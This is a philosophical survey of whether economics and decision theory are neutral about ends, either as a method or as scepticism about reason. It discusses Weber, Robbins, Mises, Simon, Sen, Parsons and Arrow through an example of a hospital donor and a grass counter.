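# Neutrality about ends in economics and decision theory: a choice of method or a thesis about reason

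## What it means for a theory to say nothing about ends

Economists mostly want to explain what people buy, save and produce, while decision theorists ask what a person should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her options. Writers in both fields usually start from what the person wants. They offer rules for pursuing aims but none for choosing them, which is often called neutrality about ends. This neutrality may be a convenience of method, or it may express a view about reason, that people can be unreasonable in how they pursue their aims but never in the aims they have.

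Suppose an adviser trained in decision theory has two clients with the same budget. One wants to fund a hospital in a town that has none. The other, based on an example in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), wants to count blades of grass for its own sake. The hospital client can build 40 beds for certain, or wait for a grant that is equally likely to leave him with 100 beds or 10. The grass client can pay students to count 40 lawns, or buy a machine that is equally likely to get through 100 lawns or break down after 10. The adviser asks each client what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be just as good as the middle outcome for certain. Both say 60 per cent. If the best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the safe plan is worth 0.6 and the gamble 0.5, so both clients should choose the safe plan. The calculation is the same for both clients, and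 it does not depend on the fact that one of the plans will treat the sick.

### Ends, preferences and thin rationality

An end, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help to bring about the end as a means. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room; form part of it, as one measure forms part of a sonata; or meet a precondition for it, as when someone registers for a conference in order to attend. Instrumental rationality is skill or correctness in choosing means to the ends one has.

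Decision theorists rarely speak of ends. They start from preferences, which are an agent's rankings of one option or outcome over another, and they dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in what the agent chooses. A utility function represents those rankings by assigning numbers to outcomes. Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the agent should weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The numbers can't be used to compare people, so the fact that both clients arrived at 0.6 does not mean that 40 lawns matter as much as 40 hospital beds.

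Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, argues that any conclusion about means and ends can be restated as a ranking of combined outcomes, but that the reverse is not always possible. In means-ends reasoning, one end is held fixed and the question is how best to reach it. A preference ranking also covers trade-offs between ends, such as the choice between a large hospital that uses up the budget and a small clinic that leaves money for a school. An adviser who takes preferences rather than ends as given therefore accepts not only the client's aims but also the client's view of how much each aim is worth in terms of the others.

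Decision theorists criticise some preferences. If the grass client prefers parks to verges, verges to football pitches and football pitches to parks, the adviser can tell her that something has gone wrong. Rules against such patterns are coherence requirements, which restrict how preferences fit together without mentioning what the agent prefers. Philosophers apply the same idea to beliefs and intentions. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note in *Structural Rationality* that the fault typically lies in a combination of attitudes, and that an observer can detect it without knowing the agent's circumstances or deciding which attitude is mistaken. Suppose the hospital client intends to open next year, believes that he must intend now to apply for a licence to do so, and does not intend to apply. The adviser can see the clash without any view about hospitals, but she cannot tell him from coherence alone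 whether to apply or to give up the hospital.

A conception of rationality is thin if it requires only coherence and good use of means. The term is common in this field largely because of the social theorist Jon Elster, who adapted it from Rawls in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster used it for a theory that requires only consistency among beliefs, among desires, and between both of these and the action for which they are reasons. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, takes textbook microeconomics as the standard example, in which a consumer has a consistent ranking of baskets of goods and picks the highest-ranked basket available.

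A broad theory also requires that the beliefs and desires themselves be rational. Elster finds this fairly easy to spell out for beliefs, since a rational belief rests on the available evidence. He finds desires harder, and proposes that "autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief". On Mongin's reading, this turns the inquiry towards how a desire came about. The fox of the fable, who stops wanting the grapes once he finds that he cannot reach them, has a desire with a suspect history. The grass client's end could pass this test if nobody pressed it on her and she did not settle for grass because everything else was out of reach, while the end of a hospital donor who gave in to family pressure could fail. Elster thinks consistency is too weak a demand on desires and ethical goodness too strong, so even his broad theory need not condemn counting grass as such.

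### Five positions behind the same silence

When the adviser declines to comment on hospitals and grass, she may regard the matter as outside her subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as offering a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. On this view, decision theorists can do their work without judging ends. To refute it, a critic would have to show that they cannot, perhaps because nobody can tell whether two choices conflict before deciding which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. Limiting the subject in this way entails none of the other positions. The adviser can accept the limit and privately think the grass client absurd, or think that no aim is absurd.

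An economist who wanted to predict the grass client's spending would have a different reason for not assessing her end. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces philosophers' interest in the theory to two lines of thought, one about how people ought to act and one about what their actions reveal about their minds. Explaining behaviour does not seem to require grading ends. Economists mostly explain changes in what people choose by changes in what they can afford, and as Mongin points out in his essay on Elster, this yields definite predictions only if preferences stay fixed in the meantime. Neutrality here is a modelling device, and evidence can count against it. If people regularly gave up ends they came to think pointless, models with fixed preferences would predict badly, and economists would have to include what people think of their ends. Accurate predictions would not show whether the ends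 deserve criticism, since a model can fit an addict's purchases perfectly. This kind of neutrality also does not oblige the economist to keep her opinions to herself or to help anyone get what they want.

Abstention from value judgments is a rule of professional conduct that Lionel Robbins took over from Max Weber. An economist who follows it makes no value judgments in her work but may study other people's. She can record that a consumer likes pork, for example, without saying whether eating pork is good. Mongin attacks the rule by trying to show, with the word "poverty", that economists cannot work under it. Two economists may disagree about whether people are poor if they have enough food, basic schooling and health care but can afford nothing more, because they disagree about how bad such a life is. Mongin also observes that "rational" is an evaluative word, though not an ethical one,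 so the adviser already breaks a strict version of the rule if she sincerely tells the grass client that circular preferences are irrational.

Saying nothing about ends limits what a theorist's work covers, but it does not entail scepticism about ends, since people can have views that they keep out of their work. Still, abstention and scepticism often occur together, because many economists, by Mongin's account, take for granted the positivist tenet that only mathematical and factual judgments are open to rational discussion. Someone who believes that has an obvious motive to abstain.

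The adviser may instead be deferring to her client. She may think that the grass client's money and time are hers to direct, or that people know their own good better than experts do. Both are value judgments, so deference conflicts with strict abstention. The way to refute deference is to find cases in which an adviser plainly should not serve a person's preferences, for example because the person has badly misunderstood what she is asking for. Deference does not entail scepticism, since an adviser can defer while thinking the client's end foolish. Scepticism also does little to support deference. If no end is more rational than another, the adviser's wish to talk her client into funding hospitals is no less rational than the client's wish to count grass, and neither has rational priority. An adviser who defers therefore needs a moral or political premise.

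Scepticism about ends is the only one of the five that is a thesis about reason. According to the sceptic, no final end is in itself more or less rational than another, and the grass client makes no error of reason that the hospital client avoids. A single irrational end would refute this, provided its irrationality did not come from a false belief or a clash with the agent's other preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit offers a possible counterexample, a man who cares in the normal way about all his future experiences except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. If scepticism is true, decision theorists are right not to grade ends for rationality, because ends do not differ in rationality. But it does not follow that assuming fixed preferences leads to good predictions, or that anyone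 should defer to a client or abstain from value judgments. A sceptic can call an end cruel and work against it, provided she does not call it irrational.

### The missing premise

A theorist is neutral as a matter of method if she leaves ends out because of her theory's purpose or because she assigns them to another inquiry. This commits her to no view on whether anyone can assess ends. She would need an argument to get from this neutrality to scepticism, and the full argument is as follows.

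1. The requirements that decision theorists place on preferences are coherence requirements, and these do not assess any final end taken by itself.
2. Coherence requirements are all that reason demands of preferences.
3. So reason does not assess any final end taken by itself.

People who argue this way tend to leave out the second step, which can be called the exhaustiveness premise. The conclusion does not follow without it, because the first step describes a theory and the third describes reason. No theorem of decision theory states this premise or could establish it. A proof shows what follows from a set of axioms, but it cannot show whether those axioms contain everything that reason demands.

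Exhaustiveness is also a stronger claim than the scepticism about ends it is used to support. Elster's requirement that desires be autonomous goes beyond coherence, but it need not imply that any end is irrational in itself. Someone who accepts this requirement must therefore reject exhaustiveness, but can still be a sceptic about ends.

A writer can easily assert the premise without noticing. *Rational Powers in Action I*, an outline of a theory of instrumental rationality, includes the remark that an isolated preference for pushpin (a children's game) over poetry is neither rational nor irrational. The remark is right, and close to trivial, if it is only about instrumental rationality, but if it is about everything that reason might have to do with poetry, it is scepticism about ends and needs a separate argument.

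Some philosophers equate rationality with coherence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip name T. M. Scanlon, John Broome and Michael Ridge, and describe a case of Broome's that supports the equation. Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does, and so, the argument goes, rationality cannot consist in responding correctly to reasons. These philosophers still accept that there are reasons, and that what a person ought to do depends on them. They can call the grass client perfectly rational and leave open whether she has most reason to do something else with her life. Exhaustiveness would yield scepticism about ends in a sense that matters to the client only if it covered reasons as well as the word "rational", and the case of Lois doesn't support extending it to reasons.

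The idea of a pure coherence requirement owes much to philosophers who opposed the view that reasons come from desires, such as Stephen Darwall in *Impartial Reason* (1983). In an example that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from him, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use the cleaver, her attitudes clash. A philosopher who thinks that every such clash is a failure to respond to reasons has to say that Jo's murderous intention gives her a strong reason to pick up the cleaver. Darwall could say that Jo is incoherent but that her intention gives her no such reason. He kept coherence separate from reasons so that the requirement to be coherent would not justify pursuing whatever end a person happens to have.

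In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, with artificial agents in mind. It holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, and he takes no stand on whether Parfit's man is irrational. A defence of the thesis that relied on scepticism about ends would therefore depend on a claim he does not make.

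### Logic, probability and the sceptic's reply

Formal logic does not evaluate premises, just as decision theory does not evaluate ends. "All grass is glass; this blade is grass; so this blade is glass" is a valid argument, and logic alone gives no grounds for objecting to it. Nobody infers that the first premise is beyond criticism, since anyone who walks across a lawn can tell that it is false.

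A more ambitious argument for the sceptical conclusion also draws on logic. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument, and accepts that if they are true the conclusion must be true, but still declines to draw the conclusion. Adding premises does not help, because he refuses to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes how the philosopher James Dreier used a practical version of this case. Someone who refused ever to pass from ends to means could not respond to any practical reason, so instrumental rationality has a special status, and Dreier concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The entry objects that even if a person needs some capacity in order to have reasons at all, this does not settle which reasons she has. That objection seems decisive. Dreier's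 step also looks odd when applied to belief. Thinkers cannot do without inference, but it hardly follows that evidence gives them no reason to believe anything until they have drawn the inference.

Probability is a closer parallel, because the adviser's calculation uses the client's probabilities as well as the client's utilities. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Someone who puts the chance of a flood on the hospital site at 1 per cent must put the chance of no flood at 99 per cent, but the axioms equally allow someone to put those chances at 90 and 10 per cent. If the grass client were certain, without any evidence, that the machine would get through a million lawns, the adviser could still run the calculation, and the result would favour the machine. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a man called Ali who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can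 fly, and that he himself cannot. He could make his beliefs consistent by concluding that he can fly, but few would call him more reasonable for it.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that philosophers now widely reject theories in epistemology on which rational belief requires only coherence. Strict subjectivists about probability, in the tradition of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, still hold that coherence is the only constraint on a person's initial beliefs. But they have to argue for this, since their opponents also accept the axioms of probability. So the fact that a theory doesn't assess its inputs is no evidence that they can't be assessed, though nothing in logic or probability shows that anyone can assess ends.

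A sceptic can grant all of this and reply that the parallels fail where it matters most. Logicians can leave premises alone because the facts determine whether they are true, and other people investigate those facts. A forecast of flooding turns out right or wrong whatever else the forecaster thinks. Nothing similar makes the grass client's end right or wrong, because a wish to count grass does not describe anything. This follows Hume, who held that passions do not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. On this view, a theory can leave beliefs for other inquiries to assess, but its silence about ends is permanent because no other inquiry can assess them. Philosophers on the other side maintain that ends answer to facts about what is worth wanting, but the sceptic doubts that there are any such facts.

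The reply is serious, but it does not depend on decision theory. It rests on a claim about what desires are and what reason can assess, and a person could accept or reject that claim without knowing what a utility function is. The reply also creates a problem for a sceptic who wants to keep decision theory as an account of what reason requires, because circular preferences do not misdescribe anything either. In another of Broome's examples, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is his only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. He does not misdescribe anything either. If reason can fault only what is true or false, it cannot fault him, and the adviser has no grounds for objecting when her client's preferences are circular. A sceptic who wants to keep those objections has to explain why reason can fault a combination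 of attitudes, none of them true or false, but can never fault one on its own.

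## What economists have said about their own neutrality

Economists took much of their language about neutrality from the German sociologist Max Weber. Nineteenth-century economists in England had contrasted "science" with "morals", or "is" with "ought". According to Mongin, in 1932 Robbins brought in Weber's way of talking about values. Weber and Robbins each made several claims about neutrality within a few pages, and only some of those claims are about reason.

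### Weber's rule for professors

Weber (1917), in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, begins by separating two questions, one of which is whether professors should preach their politics in lectures. He thought they should not, because students had to attend certain courses for their careers, nobody in the lecture hall could contradict the professor, and no training qualifies a person as a prophet. He acknowledges that this opinion is itself a value judgment, which science cannot prove, and says he respects colleagues with other ideals of education.

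The other question is a matter of logic. Weber asks investigators to keep the facts they establish separate from their own approval or disapproval of them. These facts can include what other people value. Weber found it almost inconceivable that critics thought he was forbidding the study of values, since the theory of marginal utility depends on it.

Both are demands to abstain from value judgments, and neither implies anything about whether ends can be rational. Weber would have let an anarchist teach law because he thought someone who doubts the validity of all law may notice assumptions that other lawyers miss. He also said that a lawyer need not prove that law is valuable, just as a doctor need not prove that prolonging life is always desirable.

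Later in the essay, Weber goes further. Scientists can tell people which means they need, what side effects to expect and which of their aims will conflict, but "there is no (rational or empirical) scientific procedure" for deciding between conflicting aims. He compares the clash of ultimate values to a death struggle between God and the Devil. This comes close to scepticism about ends, but Weber denies that he is a relativist and accepts that a normative ethics is possible. He also says that philosophers can trace a person's particular judgments back to the ultimate values behind them, which the person may well have misdescribed, and then work out what else those values imply.

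Weber also says that social scientists can accept the limit on their science whatever they think of his theory of value. But he weakens this point by adding that only someone who accepts a ranking of values laid down by church dogma could consistently deny the limit. Hammersley (2017) argues that most of Weber's position is sound, and that social scientists now widely reject it largely because they misunderstand it. That seems right about Weber's rule of neutrality, but his claim that values are locked in a death struggle needs a separate defence.

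### Robbins on ends, and on arguing about them

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". On his account, someone has to choose if she wants several things, lacks the time or means to have them all in full, can use her means in different ways, and cares about some of the things more than others. Manna from heaven, for example, may have been scarce, but people who could neither trade nor store it could not economise it. Robbins left out the condition about differing importance in 1932 because he thought it an unnecessary refinement, but added it in the second edition of 1935. He explains that without it, the chooser is stuck like the ass between two equally attractive bundles of hay.

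Robbins writes that economics is therefore "entirely neutral between ends". He derives this from a definition, so it limits only the subject matter of economics. His definition was in fact wider than the usual one in Britain at the time, Edwin Cannan's, which made economics the study of the causes of material welfare. Cannan's definition would have given an economist some reason to study the hospital but none to study the grass. Under Robbins's definition she can study both, because both clients have to give something up.

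In a later chapter, Robbins treats neutrality about ends as a modelling device. He says that the people in an economist's theory may be pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics or pure sensualists, and that explaining why they value what they do is not the economist's problem. He also treats perfect consistency as a modelling assumption, like perfect foresight, that helps economists study one tendency at a time. Real people can be inconsistent, wanting cheap goods while voting for tariffs, and economists can still explain what happens as a result. He allows that complete consistency may be irrational, because a shopper who compared every purchase with every other would waste time.

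He also abstained from value judgments and called economic analysis *wertfrei* (value-free), Weber's word. Yet he hoped economists would think long and hard about ethics, and compared them to botanists, who may have opinions about the layout of gardens even though botany is not aesthetics.

Robbins does not defer to people's preferences, whereas John Harsanyi later did in his work on welfare. Robbins finds nothing irrational or uneconomical in citizens voting to preserve the countryside through a tariff that they know will frustrate their own choices as consumers. Replying to the economist J. A. Hobson, he says his approach rids economics of any presumption that market valuations are ethically respectable.

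None of this requires scepticism about ends, though one sentence in Robbins's last chapter suggests it. He is contrasting disputes about means, which economists can often settle, with disputes about ends. "If we disagree about ends it is a case of thy blood or mine", he writes, or else of live and let live. A disagreement about the morality of charging interest, he says, leaves "no room for argument". He imagines a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on the ethics of usury, but they might agree on the effects of regulating the discount rate, perhaps with Lenin dissenting.

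The neutrality that Robbins derived from his definition does not support this remark, because a definition of economics cannot determine what moral philosophers are able to argue about. Just before the remark, he says that no science can resolve a disagreement about ends. This is plausible if scientists confine themselves to facts, but he then writes as if there were no other kind of argument. Even so, the remark is about how disagreements finish, not about whether one side is more rational. A committee might fail to agree on the age of the earth if one member trusted only scripture. Charging interest is also a poor example of a disagreement about final ends. Lenin and the steel magnate differ over usury partly because they differ over what lending does to borrowers, which is the sort of question Robbins wants economists to answer.

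Two pages later, Robbins commits himself further in a less famous sentence: "Rationality in choice is nothing more and nothing less than choice with complete awareness" of the rejected alternatives. If so, the grass client is rational as long as she knows what she is giving up. Robbins applies the same standard to whole societies. Someone who puts equality of incomes above everything else is rational if and only if she understands what must be given up for it. This definition resembles the exhaustiveness premise, with knowledge in place of coherence, and it implies scepticism about ends. Robbins doesn't argue for it, and he doesn't need it. He only wants to explain why economics is useful, and for that it is enough that nobody can choose rationally without knowing what they are giving up.

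The book's ending is awkward for Robbins's definition of rational choice. He says the usefulness of economics depends on an ultimate valuation, that it is desirable to choose with knowledge. With people who prefer to surrender to blind impulse, he says, "there can be no argument", and he calls their attitude a revolt against life itself. He plainly did not see surrendering to impulse as an end like any other. But a person could do so in full awareness of what she was giving up, and her choice would be rational by his definition.

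### Whether Robbins could separate economics from ethics

Robbins also claimed that economists can place ethics beside economics but never combine the two. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) finds two arguments for this claim in Robbins's book but thinks neither is very relevant to the claim.

Weber held that an investigator can and should look for the means to an end without judging the end. Mongin objects that economists work with preference rankings, and he applies this objection to Robbins's own example of Robinson Crusoe, who has too little wood both to fence his ground and to make good fires. Knowing that Crusoe wants a fence and fires does not tell an economist how to divide the wood. She needs to know how he ranks combinations, such as a short fence with a large fire against a long fence with a small one. An adviser who builds such a ranking from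 a client's loosely stated aims has to assume that it is transitive, consistent over time and so on, and Mongin counts each assumption as a value judgment.

This counts against strict abstention, but less clearly against neutrality between ends, because the adviser has not yet said anything for or against fences. She can avoid doing so unless Amartya Sen is right that nobody can judge a person's consistency without knowing what that person is trying to achieve.

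The other argument is Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from premises that are all about what is. Mongin accepts the principle but denies that it keeps the two kinds of statement apart. An economist can take "we should try to maintain full employment" as a premise, add what she knows about wages and interest rates, and draw conclusions from both. No converse principle rules out inference from "ought" to "is" either, since on some readings "we ought to do it" implies "we can do it".

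Most of what economists say about values does not contain the word "ought". They say that one situation is better than another, or more efficient. Mongin therefore extends the principle to evaluative words in general, so that a conclusion containing such a word requires a premise containing one. This version is false as it stands, because "China produces 500 million tons of steel" entails "China produces 500 million tons of steel or unemployment is bad". If logicians can rule out cases in which the evaluative word plays no part in the inference, the remaining principle is true of any vocabulary. Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who points out that conclusions about hedgehogs do not follow from premises that never mention hedgehogs. Since hedgehogs are still open to rational inquiry, the principle does not show that values are beyond it.

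Robbins therefore needs more than a preference for pure research to keep normative work out of economics. The economist John Neville Keynes, Maynard's father, had argued in 1891 that people who pursue knowledge for its own sake will in the end serve practical needs better. That argument supports a division of labour between positive and normative economics, which leaves room for both. Robbins could exclude the normative branch by claiming that value judgments express only feelings, so that nobody can investigate them rationally. The philosopher A. J. Ayer made this view, emotivism, famous in 1936, and Mongin sees a version of it in the remark about blood. He adds that few philosophers now accept emotivism, and that even those who do would probably agree that people can discuss values rationally.

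If Mongin is right, the sceptical thesis was a premise Robbins needed to exclude ethics, and he neither derived it from neutrality nor had independent support for it. His neutrality between ends can still limit what economics covers, but the critique removes any reason to think it also limits what people can argue about.

One of Mongin's examples is weaker than the rest. He notes that an end usually serves further ends and so is open to analysis, and recalls that monetary economists of the 1970s argued peacefully over Milton Friedman's proposal to let the money supply grow at a fixed rate. But they valued that rule for the low and stable inflation it was supposed to bring, so the example does not show what happens when there is no further end to appeal to. Robbins had anticipated this point when he explained that a country cannot have both stable prices and stable exchange rates, and said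 that these "ends" are obviously subordinate to others.

Some historians, and Robbins himself, have replied that his critics misunderstood him. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* describes the dispute. Cannan complained in 1932 that an economist who was neutral between ends could not tell anyone how to become better off, although people endowed chairs of economics in the hope of such advice. Lindley Fraser feared that practical questions would fall to "demagogues and fanatics". Robbins answered that nobody wanted to stop economists from discussing policy, and that they need only admit that science does not support their statements about what ought to be done. His defenders distinguish economic science from political economy, which uses value judgments openly and allows economists to give advice. Robbins gave a lecture on this distinction in 1981.

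This is a good answer to Cannan, but it settles only in what capacity an economist may speak about ends, not whether she could have reasons for what she says. In 1927 Robbins wrote that economists need not deny themselves "the liberty of dogmatizing", which suggests he thought they could have no such reasons.

Scarantino concludes that many of Robbins's early critics understood him and disagreed. Ralph Souter, for instance, pointed out in 1933 that formal logic is a science even though it sets out how people ought to reason. This example refutes the claim that no science is normative, but it does not show that any science can assess ends, because the norms of logic concern how thoughts fit together, not what people should want.

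### Mises and the Buddhist monk

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist whom Robbins often cites, stated the sceptical thesis outright. In *Human Action* (1949), he says it is "nonsensical" to call ultimate ends rational or irrational. In his example, a man who wants to be as rich as Croesus is no more or less rational than a Buddhist monk who wants to be poor.

Mises was answering critics who said that economists assume people care mainly about material comfort, when people care more about myths and ideals. His reply that economists study all purposive action, whatever its purpose, would have been enough on its own. Robbins answered the same complaint by saying that the people economists study could be egoists or ascetics, and he did not have to say which of them was rational.

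Mises's reason is that thinking can neither analyse an ultimate end nor reduce it to anything further. Nobody can justify an ultimate end by naming a further end it serves, because then it would not be ultimate. But his conclusion follows only if the only way to assess an end is to ask what further end it serves. Parfit's man is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but not as a means to anything, and people who think him irrational object to the indifference itself. Mises would have to show that their objection makes no sense, but he only asserts it.

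A more charitable reading is that "rational" covers all purposive conduct, as opposed to reflexes. Mises uses the word this way early in the book, and Robbins defends him against critics by explaining that this is what Mises meant. In that sense no end is more rational than another, but neither is any choice of means, so a patient who treats an infection with a magic charm is as rational as one who takes antibiotics. The thesis is then true by definition and no longer concerns what reason can criticise. It can apply to the grass client only if "rational" means something a person can fail to be, and Mises's definition does not support the thesis in that sense.

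Mises is more careful about policy. He says that an economist who calls minimum wages bad means that their effects are contrary to the purposes of the people who recommend them. She can therefore criticise a measure without adding a purpose of her own, provided she knows what its supporters want. Weber had already seen that this could be difficult, because people who seem to share an end often find, once they discuss means, that they had understood that end differently.

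### Friedman's aside and Simon's argument

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman suggests that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. For example, supporters and opponents of the minimum wage both want everyone to earn a living wage, in his view, but disagree about whether the law would help. He thinks economists can hope to remove such disagreements, whereas differences in basic values are "differences about which men can ultimately only fight".

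In the body of his essay, Friedman's neutrality is a modelling device and a limit on what positive economists study. His remark that people can ultimately only fight over differences in basic values goes further. Like Robbins's remark, it is a claim about how disputes end, and Friedman's case does not depend on it. If most disputes come from different predictions, as he argues, better economics will reduce them whether or not people can reason about values. If the two sides of the minimum wage debate instead want different things, he has given no reason to think they must fight.

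Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, argued for neutrality as a thesis about reason. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he writes that reason is "wholly instrumental" and compares it to a gun for hire. People can use it to work out how to reach a goal, but not which goal to pursue. He argues that all reasoning needs premises, and that a conclusion about what to do needs a value among them, which cannot be derived from facts alone. His test case is Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. He thinks readers who reject the book's conclusions do so because they reject its factual claims and its values, not because they have found a flaw in its logic.

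Simon is right that reasoning needs premises, but this applies to claims of fact as much as to values. Logic alone does not refute Hitler's racial theories; a reader has to look at the evidence. Weighing evidence is surely part of reason, so Simon needs a separate argument, based on the nature of values, that nothing comparable is possible for aims.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker recommend that economists assume tastes are stable and much the same from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They justify the assumption by the explanations it leads to, so it is openly a choice of method and does not address whether a taste can be irrational.

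### Economists who kept the method and rejected the thesis

The American economist Frank Knight accepted that economists have to treat wants as given if they are to have a science at all, but in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922) he denied that wants really are given. He argued that people are more concerned with finding out what is worth wanting than with getting what they already want, and that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". Someone who takes up serious music, for example, hopes to acquire a taste she thinks better than the one she has, not just to satisfy an existing one.

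Knight thought this limited economics as a science, since theorists cannot treat people's wants as fixed when people are constantly trying to change them. His argument is therefore first an objection to modelling wants as fixed. It is weaker against scepticism, because a sceptic can say that the wish for better wants is one more want, and that "better" here means only "preferred". Knight thought that this reply would turn ethics into a kind of glorified economics, and that people who criticise their own tastes are looking for something they could be wrong about. He was probably right about how it seems to them, but the sceptic disputes that there is anything for them to be wrong about.

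Sen answered Robbins from inside formal economics. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he calls a value judgment basic for a person if she would hold to it whatever the facts were. Suppose someone says that a rise in national income makes a country better off, and a critic asks whether she would still say so if the poor had become much poorer. If she hesitates, her judgment was not basic, and they can use facts to continue the argument. Robbins's remark about blood could apply only to basic judgments, and Sen points out that nobody can establish that a judgment is basic, because a person who has held to it in every case she has considered may give it up in the next one.

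Mongin credits Sen with fighting the positivist tenet that many economists take for granted. Sen's argument leaves open the possibility that some ends are basic and cannot be assessed by reasoning. But it shows that people are never in a position to declare that they have reached such an end and stop the discussion, as Robbins's remark advised them to do. Sen could argue this while using preference rankings and axioms like everyone else in his field.

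Subroto Roy, in *Philosophy of Economics* (1989), argues that the leading economists of the twentieth century were nearly all sceptics, whatever their politics. He says they believed that people can argue about policy until they reach basic values, which reason cannot settle, and he traces this belief to Hume. Much of his evidence comes from what these economists, including Robbins and Friedman, wrote about method.

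Such passages show that the thesis was a commonplace, and Mongin's remark about what economists take for granted also suggests this. But a quotation helps Roy only if its author denies that anyone can reason about ends, not just that economists do so in their professional work, and the two denials often sound alike. Simon's statement meets this test, and so does Mises's if "rational" has its ordinary sense. "Economics is not concerned with ends as such", which Robbins repeats throughout his book, does not meet it, although his definition of rational choice does. Believing the thesis also differs from relying on it. Robbins needed it to exclude ethics from economics but not for his account of scarcity, and Friedman could have deleted his clause about fighting without changing another line. The quotations are therefore good evidence that the opinion was widespread, but weaker evidence that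 the economics depended on it.

### Parsons on random ends

The sociologist Talcott Parsons had made a similar accusation against economists half a century before Roy. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937) he examined a tradition he called utilitarian, which he traced from Hobbes and Locke through the classical economists. Its members explained action as individuals' choice of efficient means to their ends, and they said nothing about how those ends are related to one another. Parsons thought this omission harmless as long as theorists remembered they had made it. But if they took the theory for a complete account of how people act, they were committed to the claim that ends have no significant relations, and so are "random in the statistical sense".

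Parsons went on to describe a dilemma. If ends are random, nothing prevents them from conflicting, and the theorist cannot explain why people live in tolerable order rather than in Hobbes's war of all against all. If the theorist instead attributes ends to heredity and environment, people no longer choose them in any real sense. His own answer was that members of a society share values.

The claim that ends are random concerns how ends are distributed and what explains them, so it differs from scepticism about whether some ends are better than others. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the guesses may scatter at random and some will still be better than others. Everyone in a village might share one end, for reasons a sociologist could explain, and that end might still be foolish. Parsons's charge and the criticism of Robbins concern the same form of mistake, in which a theorist leaves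 a question out and later writes as if it had no answer.

Parsons's charge that these writers treated wants as random fits some of them better than others. Hobbes described people whose desires conflict, but he also thought that nearly all of them fear violent death, and he built his case for the state on that shared fear. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the generation before Robbins, is an exception by Parsons's own account. Marshall refused to take wants as given because he thought that people's activities shape their wants and characters. Parsons argues that Marshall could not fit this insight into his economic theory. He may be right, but Marshall did not think wants were random, since he had a view about where they come from.

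Parsons had criticised Robbins directly in a 1934 article. Scarantino reports that he warned there that an economics without norms would shrink into behaviourism. This was unfair to Robbins, who calls behaviourism a "queer cult" in the *Essay* and insists that economists understand choice from inner experience. The *Essay* also does not treat any one person's ends as random. Robbins requires them to have an order of importance, and his theory of value depends on it. He acknowledges that he does not explain where this order comes from.

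Robbins goes further, however, when he discusses a study of the demand for herrings in 1907–8. He argues that economists should never rely on such figures later, because there is no reason to think that the same causes will go on operating. For the valuation of particular goods, he writes, there is "an overwhelming probability that constancy is not to be expected". This is a prediction about tastes, and his definition of economics does not support it. Testing it would require studying what people want over many years, and Robbins has just told his readers not to expect much from such studies. Parsons has a point here, although tastes that change for many different reasons are still not random. They may follow patterns that an economist who takes tastes as given has no reason to look for.

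## Deference to people's preferences in welfare economics

Welfare economists tell governments that one policy is better than another, a judgment Robbins thought could not be scientific. Most of them judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. Their usual reason is that economists should not overrule people about their own lives, which Thoma (2020) calls an anti-paternalist ideal.

### Arrow and the Pareto criterion

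In 1950 Arrow asked, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, whether a community could have a procedure for combining its members' rankings of policies into a single ranking. He expanded the article into a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, the following year. Arrow takes the members' rankings as given and lets each person rank policies by any standard. One person may care only about being richer than his neighbours, another about how equal incomes are. Arrow requires only that each person can compare any two policies and that each person's comparisons are coherent.

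Suppose the hospital client and the grass client share a fund, each cares only about his or her own project, and nobody else's wishes count. Plan A pays for 40 beds and 40 lawns, plan B for 40 beds and 50 lawns, and plan C for 60 beds and 10 lawns. Under the Pareto criterion, a plan is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Plan B is better than plan A, because the grass client prefers it and the hospital client doesn't mind. The criterion does not rank plan C against the other two, because the clients disagree. An adviser who thinks that counting grass wastes a life may see no gain in ten more lawns. If she still calls plan B an improvement, she has deferred to the grass client's preference without changing her mind about the value of counting grass.

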